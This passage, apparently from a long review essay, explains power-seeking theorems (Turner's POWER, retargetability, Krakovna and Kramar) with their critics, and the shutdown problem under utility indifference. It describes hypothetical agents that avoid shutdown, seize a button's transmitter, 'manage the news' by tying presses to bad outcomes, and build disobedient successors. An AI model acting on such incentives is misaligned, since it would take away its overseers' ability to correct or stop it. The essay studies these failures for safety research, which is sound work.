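Empowerment can also miss a real difference in control. Suppose an agent visits a left or right room in the morning and again in the afternoon. In one building the morning choice fixes the afternoon one, while in another the agent can choose again. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at either time, because two rooms are reachable. But the agent can go left in the morning and right in the afternoon only in the second building, and a goal that rewards this combination gives that building more POWER.

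Turner and colleagues concede that measuring the information between actions and whole paths might repair empowerment. They prefer POWER for MDPs because it starts from the value an agent can attain. Additional options also affect the two measures very differently. Going from 1,000 equally accessible end states to 2,000 adds one bit of empowerment, but with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it raises POWER by only about 0.0005, because the best of 1,000 random rewards is already close to 1. Which measure is more sensible depends on the purpose. POWER is defined in terms of goals, but it requires a distribution over them.

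Neither measure accounts for what the agent knows. Some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, so POWER treats that person as able to win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. They imagine an environment with five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Learning to reach the three easy states raises this to 3/4, and learning to reach all five raises it to 5/6. The main theorems, however, use the original definition.

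### The symmetry argument

Independent uniform rewards are convenient but poorly describe the goals people give to AI systems. The paper's central argument does not assume them. Any three distinct rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the end states in six ways. For each assignment, the robot maximizes its average reward in the long run.

| A (off) | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
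| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | corridor |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | corridor |

The corridor wins four times out of six. The proof does not depend on listing the cases:

1. Take an assignment in which switching off is best, so that A has the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. B now has the highest reward, and the corridor is best.
3. Swapping again restores the original, so two different assignments can never turn into the same one. At least as many assignments therefore favour the corridor as favour switching off.
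4. The assignments in which C has the highest reward also favour the corridor, and the swap has not used them. They give the corridor its strict majority.

In the general theorem, the end states can also be cycles that the agent repeats forever, or random patterns of visits. If swapping some states turns every long-run outcome in one set into an outcome in another, the second set contains a copy of the first. Provided the remaining outcomes share no states with these two sets, agents that maximize average reward "tend to" end up in the set containing the copy. A separate theorem covers every value of γ, but it requires the copy to match step by step. In the interview, Turner gives the example of choosing between asking a friend for a lift and telling the friend to get out of your life. A person who insults the friend can still do everything else on their list, but can no longer get the lift.

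Shutdown is a single outcome, and any other state the agent could stay in counts as a copy of it, so average-reward maximizers tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. Keeping the game's rules but ignoring its usual score, they conclude that most reward functions still favour escaping the ghosts, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

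### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" in terms of orbits, not as a count of all possible goals. A reward function's "orbit" contains every function made by rearranging its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second, ignoring members that favour neither. The same definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single known reward function is a special case.

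This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because it allows an exact tie. When the larger set has an extra option, the theorem adds only that the reverse tendency fails, so at least one orbit has a strict majority. A reward function that gives every state the same reward has only one arrangement, which favours neither action.

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote in which each arrangement gets one vote. They point out that some arrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions. If designers reliably chose rewards from the minority that favour shutdown, the theorem would still be true but would not describe their systems. Its practical relevance therefore depends on how hard it is to engineer a reward function in that minority.

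The result also depends on what the modeller counts as a separate state. If rooms B and C were one state, or if the robot had two distinct ways of being off, neither action would have a majority. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if every game of Pac-Man ends on the same screen, whatever the player did before, an agent that maximizes average reward has no general tendency to stay alive. Turner agreed, and accepted that such agents are then a bad model of how we expect smart agents to behave. One could instead study agents that discount the future slightly, because what happens before the last screen still matters to them.

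The tendency also depends on attaching rewards to states. Turner said in the interview that if goals can depend on the entire history of actions and observations, the tendency vanishes in deterministic worlds. Suppose the robot can press one of two buttons after switching off, though neither does anything. Two histories now begin with switching off and two begin with the corridor, one for each room. If every history can have its own reward, neither action has an advantage.

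The theorems also assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold beyond these assumptions. But in a note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner later called the version about optimal policies "practically irrelevant to alignment" and moved to a different model.

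Even under all these assumptions, the theorems establish only part of Omohundro's claim. They cover survival, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent only crudely. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources, which was Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main result. They also say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would take power away from others.

### How Turner found the definition

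The idea of measuring an agent's ability to achieve many goals came from "attainable utility preservation", a practical method Turner had been working on. It is meant to stop an AI system from causing damage that its designers forgot to mention, and it does this by penalizing the system for changing its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. In one test environment, the shorter route to the agent's target involves pushing a box into a corner, from which the agent cannot retrieve it, and the penalty favours a slightly longer route that avoids this.

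The method did well in such tests, but Turner told AXRP that he could not formally explain why random goals should have anything to do with side effects people care about. He began working through very small MDPs to find out, and realized that the answer would also help explain instrumental convergence.

For a time, he suspected that there was no clean explanation, just a collection of separate facts. He kept writing down small examples and problems he could not yet solve. He discovered early on that an agent's incentives change with how much it discounts future rewards. Then, for about a year, he tried every three months or so to extend the results beyond special cases, but made no headway until he had "the insight in the proper form".

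Much of the difficulty seems to have been in finding the right concepts, even though that year was not spent looking for the formula for POWER. The paper's main text has 22 numbered definitions and only eight numbered results. Once the question is how many rearrangements of a reward function favour an action, it can be answered with a swap simple enough to do by hand, though the proof for general environments takes more mathematical maturity.

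Turner at first thought one of his theorems showed that optimal policies tend to seek power in general. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that it did not. Nobody had found an error in the proofs, and the correction was to state the conditions under which the claim holds.

On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave several reasons for trusting the definition. The French word *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to", which suggests that the formula matches ordinary usage. The definition also has good formal properties, and the theorems look like the ones a good definition would produce. The last reason resembles the one Shannon gave for his definition of entropy.

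Some alignment researchers had assumed that agents would always tend to seek power, and they became suspicious of Turner's model when he found exceptions. Turner, however, thought that even very good philosophical arguments often gloss over details. The exception in the teleporter example supports his view, because it makes sense without any mathematics. But in the example with a single Pac-Man screen, the model gives an answer that even Turner did not expect of a smart agent, which supports the sceptics.

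In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used a different formalism, defining power and instrumental convergence in an abstract decision-theoretic framework. He too reached a qualified conclusion, that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

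## Power-seeking: the change of model and the critics

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that explains the theorems informally. In it, he called his work on optimal policies "practically irrelevant to alignment" and, in the same sentence, called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims". He withdrew none of the theorems, but he rejected the post's picture of reward functions as "cripplingly unrealistic".

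### What reward does in training

The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent tries different actions, and an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the agent's neural network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that this training affects how the network behaves in new situations but does not guarantee that it will pursue reward there.

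Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, describe an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. It received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An optimal policy for the training reward would have gone to the coin.

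Turner and colleagues had written that they expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Experiments with trained networks could show that a theorem about optimal policies describes the wrong kind of agent, but they could not refute the theorem itself.

### Retargetability

By the time he wrote the note, Turner had already changed the model. His 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli starts from any procedure that takes a setting θ and chooses an outcome from either a set A or a set B. The setting might be a utility function or any other list of numbers that can be rearranged. The procedure is "retargetable" from A to B if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If *n* different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times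 as many favour B as favour A. The proof is the same kind of count as before, matching each setting that favours A with *n* different settings that favour B.

This does not require the agent to choose the best option. A satisficer, for example, accepts any option that is good enough. Suppose Pac-Man can die immediately, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches its threshold.

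| Death | Cherry | Apple | Threshold 8 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | death or cherry | any |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | death or apple | any |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | death or cherry | any |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | cherry or apple | any |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | death or apple | any |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | cherry or apple | any |

With a threshold of 8, the satisficer behaves like an optimal agent and eats fruit in four cases out of six. With a threshold of 4, death is never more likely than fruit, and in two cases fruit is certain. With a threshold of 0, the chance of fruit is always two in three. Lowering the threshold does not change the average chance of death across the six cases, which stays at one in three. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes is retargetable in this way,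 unlike a procedure that always chooses death.

The procedure can also be the whole training process. The setting is then the reward function the designers supply, and the output is the probability that training produces an agent that ends up in A or B. This removes the assumption Turner had come to reject, that the trained agent maximizes reward. The agent only has to change its behaviour in a suitable way when the designers change the reward.

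Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, whatever rewards it receives for collecting items. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can train agents for many tasks. On this view, the agents of 2022 could not learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, which is why they did not resist it.

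The answer still depends on what the rewards are assigned to. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to first moves, at least four times as many reward arrangements favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down. If rewards are assigned to the final screen instead, and the player will die unless it climbs down, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens. The theorem covers both cases but cannot show which one resembles a real training process.

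Applying the theorem to real systems means assuming that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, which Turner and Tadepalli call speculation. As with the earlier theorems, it also means assuming that designers do not reliably pick their rewards from the safe minority. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

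### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, tried to say more about the goals a trained agent might have. They define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random.

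Now suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down, and that from there it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of the new states leaves the training rewards as they were, so the rearranged goal still fits the training. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Shutting down yields its reward once. The agent can revisit some other states, and if it discounts the future little enough, the discounted number of visits to such a state, *V*, is more than 1.
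2. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times the reward of that other state, and therefore larger.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger one *V* times or the smaller one once, so it avoids shutdown.
4. With *n* such states there are *n* different swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, that is 90%.

The proof is sound, but the model makes shutdown less attractive than the earlier model, in which the agent kept collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. It also assumes that training gives no information about how the agent values new states. CoinRun suggests otherwise, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both specify what to do in a new level rather than assigning a random value to every new screen. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal and the complete break from training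 among six simplifying assumptions that they would like later work to relax or test.

### What the theorems leave out

Philosophers objected to parts of the formalization that Turner had not changed. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the fear of catastrophe. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without wanting to obliterate every rival.

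Thorstad sees "premise shifting" in the use of these theorems, since they show that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but the step from there to disempowerment is left as conjecture. The word "power" adds to the problem because, in Turner's sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales.

Tarsney's partial reply is that the theorems can be useful without supporting the whole argument. If agents have a default tendency to seek power, and nobody can be very confident before deployment that training has removed it, then building very capable agents is risky. The other premises, including the difficulty of alignment, need their own arguments, which Tarsney does not try to supply.

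### Counting and probability

Thorstad also objects that counting rearrangements does not show what is likely, given the choices designers actually make. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, for instance, the agent strips the human region of resources because it gives that region little weight. Thorstad points out that the designers could give the region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it.

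Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this into the objection that rearrangements are "motivationally inert". Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it does not show that the first person could easily have had those preferences. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely.

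A second example, the "Dreamland Problem", applies the theorem to a case where the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If our robot were patient and had ten such states and two ordinary rooms, it would choose Dreamland with probability 10/12. So either there is an easy way to make most agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer plausible, but says that it also undermines the original argument, because if adding states to Dreamland makes no difference to the agent, we cannot conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

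Retargetability offers a way to accept that second answer: count only the outcomes between which changing the reward can redirect the trained agent, regardless of how many states a diagram shows. But getting that count would require studying the training process, which the theorem takes as given.

The two sides disagree most about what training does. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, but he doubts that capable systems would make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the plan as wrong, but weak evidence about how an agent would act given real opportunities. Thorstad's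 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, though he thinks those who predict catastrophe should have to argue that the motivation will be missing.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. The agent, called Sia, gives a numerical rating to each complete way the world might go, including its own actions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might therefore prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources. Gallow assumes that the ratings are independent, have the same average, and are each equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount.

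For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with Turner's theorem, because a first step can be useful for most goals even if no complete plan is. Our robot has three plans: switch off, go to room B or go to room C. Each is as likely to beat any one of the others as to lose to it, but two of the three begin by driving into the corridor.

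Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, Sia will very probably wait on the first day, because most plans involve waiting. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option with four equally likely outcomes is the average of four random numbers, so it is less likely to be extremely high than the utility of an option with one certain outcome.

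Gallow disagrees with Turner about whether a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play it than to take the safe option. It is also unclear whether eliminating humans would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force us to make decisions. Gallow concludes that these biases do not by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome.

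The third bias he finds is towards preserving one's own desires, because an agent whose desires change may later choose something it does not want now. He considers this the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow replied to critics online that any objection should be to the distribution of desires, and asked which other distribution they would use. That is a fair question for anyone defending the theorems, but it also applies to his own results, because random desires don't describe a trained system any better when they lead to a reassuring conclusion.

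### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney objects that Turner's first model assumes too much about goals and environments, in particular that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. His own model is a finite tree of choices and chance events whose branches end in outcomes, each with a utility. His only assumptions about the utilities are that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

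Power in this model is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney compares positions in the tree in four ways:

1. One position offers every lottery that another does, and more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose it.
2. It extends the other's range in every direction. A random agent chooses it with probability 1.
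3. It offers more lotteries, but only after we relabel the outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.
4. It extends the range in every direction after relabelling. A random agent is more likely than not to choose it.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also show when an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. The results also apply, at least roughly, to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing.

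Many pairs of positions cannot be ranked in any of the four ways, and Tarsney proves that no other definition can rank them all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which position a random agent prefers depends on which kind of agent is more common, and someone who knows nothing about agents' goals cannot determine that.

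This limits what a better formula can achieve. Shannon's requirements determined a single measure of uncertainty, up to a constant, but no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are entirely unknown. POWER avoids this problem only because someone supplies a distribution of reward functions.

Tarsney does find one case where ignorance matters less. Almost every agent in the model is attracted to the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get that ability. The tendency to seek power would therefore be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of an AI among many rivals. Even absolute power need not take anything away from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked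 for different toppings, all of them have absolute power over the order.

### Where the error lay

None of these objections identifies a mistake in a proof. Turner himself objected to using an optimal policy to represent a trained agent, and he could correct this with a new definition while keeping most of the counting argument. Noticing that the argument had never needed optimality took mathematical maturity, but more work on the proofs would not have revealed that reward in the model differed from reward in training. Seeing that required knowledge of how people train neural networks.

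The theorems still use rearrangements after the change of model. Rearrangements give "a wide range of goals" an exact meaning and make the proofs short, but they represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals. The people who train an agent know something about its goals. The theorems don't cover how much those people know, or how reliably training gives an agent the goals they intend.

The mathematics made the choice of model easier to criticize. Thorstad could build Dreamland because the theorem specifies exactly when one set of options counts as larger than another, and Tarsney could prove that part of the problem would remain under any definition of power. Omohundro's original argument about the chess-playing robot was too vague to be criticized in either way.

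## Accepting shutdown: the utility-indifference model

The power-seeking theorems are about how many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Other researchers have tried to write down a goal that would not have this effect. They started from the intuition that a safe AI would neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about. An agent that wanted to be switched off might do something alarming to make people do it.

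A few lines of code are enough to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. But an agent that can plan and edit its own code may work out that stopping would keep it from achieving its goal, which would give it a reason to disable the button or delete those lines. The utility-indifference model is an attempt to design an agent whose goal gives it no such reason.

### Two utility functions and a button

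*Utility indifference*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, credits Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University with the first technical proposal. In his 2010 paper, also titled *Utility indifference*, Armstrong imagined an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands and a person in another room ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would neutralize the detonator or the person first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler.

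Designers could arrange this without understanding the AI's utility function *u*. They pick an event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives to go off if *X* comes out as 1. For any history leading up to *X*, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if *X* comes out as 1, and U₀ its expected utility if *X* comes out as 0. In worlds where *X* is 1, they replace *u* with

*v* = *u* − U₁ + U₀.

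The average of *v* over those worlds is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, so the AI expects the same utility either way. This method, called utility indifference, adjusts an agent's utilities so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown signal.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replaced the quantum measurement with a button that programmers can press. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the others worked at MIRI. They called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Their model has a utility function *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function *S* that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function *U* that meets five requirements:

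1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *N*.

Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent. They wanted a small model of correction in general. They also took *S* as given, which they admitted was unrealistic, since an agent constructing a building might endanger people if it simply let go of the machinery.

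*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement from the list, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

Soares and colleagues rejected penalizing the agent for blocking the shutdown button or deceiving its programmers. They argued that the agent would still have a reason to keep running, so it would just look for tricks that the designers' definition of deception did not cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

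### A walk through London

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of alignment theory is discussed, gave a concrete example under the post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025). Bob, who represents the AI, is walking through London to Tower Bridge. When he arrives, he will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice, who represents the operator, carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob's goal changes to reaching St Paul's Cathedral.

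Suppose it is 10 pm, and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. The bridge is then worth £100 to him, and at the same rate the cathedral would be worth £90. There is a 50% chance that Alice is about to press the button.

If Bob wants only the money from the bridge, he gets nothing if Alice presses the button, so his expected payoff is £50. If he spends five minutes taking the transmitter from her, he is certain to get £95. He therefore takes it, just as a plain maximizer blocks its shutdown button.

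Now suppose that Bob earns his money at the cathedral instead if the button is pressed. He expects £95 if he leaves Alice alone. But if he can stop her by giving up one minute, he gets £99, so he still stops her. He would leave her alone only if a press were worth at least £98. If the cathedral were much closer and worth £110, he would press the button himself. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent will give up some utility to prevent a press when shutting down is worth too little to it, and to cause one when shutting down is worth too much.

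An obvious fix is to add £10 to the reward at the cathedral, so that both destinations are worth £100. This works only while the two values stay equal. If a closed road adds 15 minutes to the walk to the bridge, the bridge is worth £85 and the cathedral is still worth £100, so Bob presses the button. If he finds a short cut to the bridge, he has a reason to stop Alice again. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

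In the commenter's version, a device calculates the adjustment when someone presses the button. It calculates Bob's expected reward for each destination from his current location, then adds or subtracts the difference. At the start it would add £10. After the road closure it would subtract £5, because Bob's expected reward is £85 for the bridge and £90 for the cathedral. Bob then expects £85 whether or not anyone presses the button, so he has nothing to gain by touching it.

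### Why the incentive cancels

The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps. The agent takes an action *a*, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. Its utility is

*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button, and
*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where the compensation is

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

The notation E[*N* | no press; *a*] means the expected value of *N* after action *a*, averaged over the cases in which nobody presses the button. The compensation gives the agent what it would expect from normal operation and takes away what it expects from shutting down. The incentive then cancels as follows:

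1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[*N* | no press; *a*].
2. If somebody does, it expects E[*S* | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*). The two *S* terms cancel, which again leaves E[*N* | no press; *a*].
3. If the probability of a press is *p*, the agent's overall expectation is (1 − *p*) × E[*N* | no press; *a*] + *p* × E[*N* | no press; *a*], which is just E[*N* | no press; *a*].

The probability *p* no longer appears, so the agent will not give up any utility to change it. The agent also shuts down after a button press, because *f*(*a*) is by then fixed and the best final action is the one that maximises *S*.

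### What the agent neglects

Before anyone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes *N* and believes that nobody will ever press the button. As the commenter pointed out, Bob will not give up even a second to take a route near both landmarks, however likely Alice is to change his destination. He also would not take a minute to replace a flat battery in his radio receiver. *Learning values versus indifference* makes the general point that an indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate or preserve the process that changes its goal.

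The neglect is more serious when the agent builds other machines. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose *N* is 99 and *S* is 0 if the machines obey the shutdown button, and *N* is 100 and *S* is −1,000 if they don't. The compensation, *N* − *S*, is then 99 for obedient machines and 1,100 for disobedient ones, which makes up for all the damage under *S*. The agent therefore expects 99 with obedient machines and 100 with disobedient ones, so it builds the disobedient ones, however much damage they would do after a press. The same reasoning applies to an agent rewriting its own code.

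Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in front of *S*, which rewards the agent for making shutdown go badly. Soares and colleagues trace it to a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements on their list, since a true maximizer of *N* would take the extra unit and leave the machines disobedient. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would not help, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They note that *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) has a version of indifference that avoids this failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles.

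Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later separated three goals of such methods. One is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate it. Another is to move smoothly from one reward function to another. The third is "effective disbelief", where the agent acts as though an event could never happen. Acting as though nobody will press the button can therefore be either a defect or the intended behavior, depending on the designer's goal.

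### Managing the news

The 2015 formula also fails to remove the agent's incentive to influence the button, though it seems to. Suppose that under *N* the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*N* | no press; *a*] is 10. The formula credits the agent with 10 even when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm.

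Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. This behavior violates the third requirement and could be dangerous outside a toy example. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

Armstrong's original setting made this harder. He preferred a quantum measurement for *X* because its probability stays constant, and he warned that if the AI became certain how *X* would turn out, the adjustment might require dividing zero by zero. When people or a small arm press a button instead, nothing keeps the probability of a press constant.

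The arm works because E[*N* | no press; *a*] is an average over the worlds in which nobody presses the button, and the arm ensures that the coin lands heads in all of them. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, with the compensation set to what the agent would have received in the same circumstances if nobody had pressed the button. After tails that is 0, so building the arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who has published several designs for corrigible agents, thinks that the 2015 attempt failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. Bob's device avoids the mistake too, since it starts from his position and the traffic at the moment of the press. Once a closed road has cut his expected reward to £85, pressing the button gets him £85.

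Arbital describes another attempt, which gives *N* and *S* fixed weights, such as 75% and 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then cares how well shutdown goes, but it again manages the news. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The Earth is then safe in every world without a press, and those worlds carry 75% of the weight, so the agent acts as though it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed treating the press as an outside intervention with no causes, so that the agent gains nothing by tying it to the asteroid. Arbital's article reports a suspicion that such an agent might misjudge the real world, because it could no longer account for real correlations between the button and other things.

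### Indifference against sane bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that part of the difficulty does not depend on any particular formula. It considers two conditions on an agent's preferences. The "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions make a button press equally likely. The "weak indifference" condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it is better both when someone presses the button and when nobody does, even if the two actions differ in how likely they make a press.

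The proof uses a story in which the event is the outcome of a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a peacemaker who will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, so that king's country has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
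|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland.

1. Northland will probably lose, so sane betting means switching the bet to Southland.
2. Sending that bet to Southland instead saves the fee, which is better by 0.1 whoever wins. Weak indifference therefore favours sending the courier to Southland.
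3. Southland will now probably lose, so sane betting means switching the bet to Northland.
4. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee again, and the agent is back where it started.

The agent prefers each plan to the one before it, and the first plan to the last. A similar case exists for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes, so no agent with consistent preferences can always satisfy both conditions.

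Weak indifference is one way to formalize the second and third requirements of the 2015 paper, and sane betting is one way to formalize the fifth. The compensated agent stays indifferent but bets badly. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain. Bob would make similar bets with money if his device covered his gambling losses.

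The proof does not rule out a corrigible agent, and its author recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and harmless ways. A commenter argued that sane betting was never desirable. Suppose an AI that wants to make people more intelligent could either run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so the probabilities are equal, and sane betting favours the virus because it works sooner. The condition compares how likely people are to press the button but ignores their reasons, which the intuition about the off-switch was largely about.

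### The workshops and the reply

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligent AI with present methods would kill everyone. Its online resources include a history of the shutdown problem, which the LessWrong user Raemon reposted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. According to this account, MIRI held workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and "nobody came up with a really good idea." The failure does not mean that researchers have exhausted the possibilities, according to the same account, because the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

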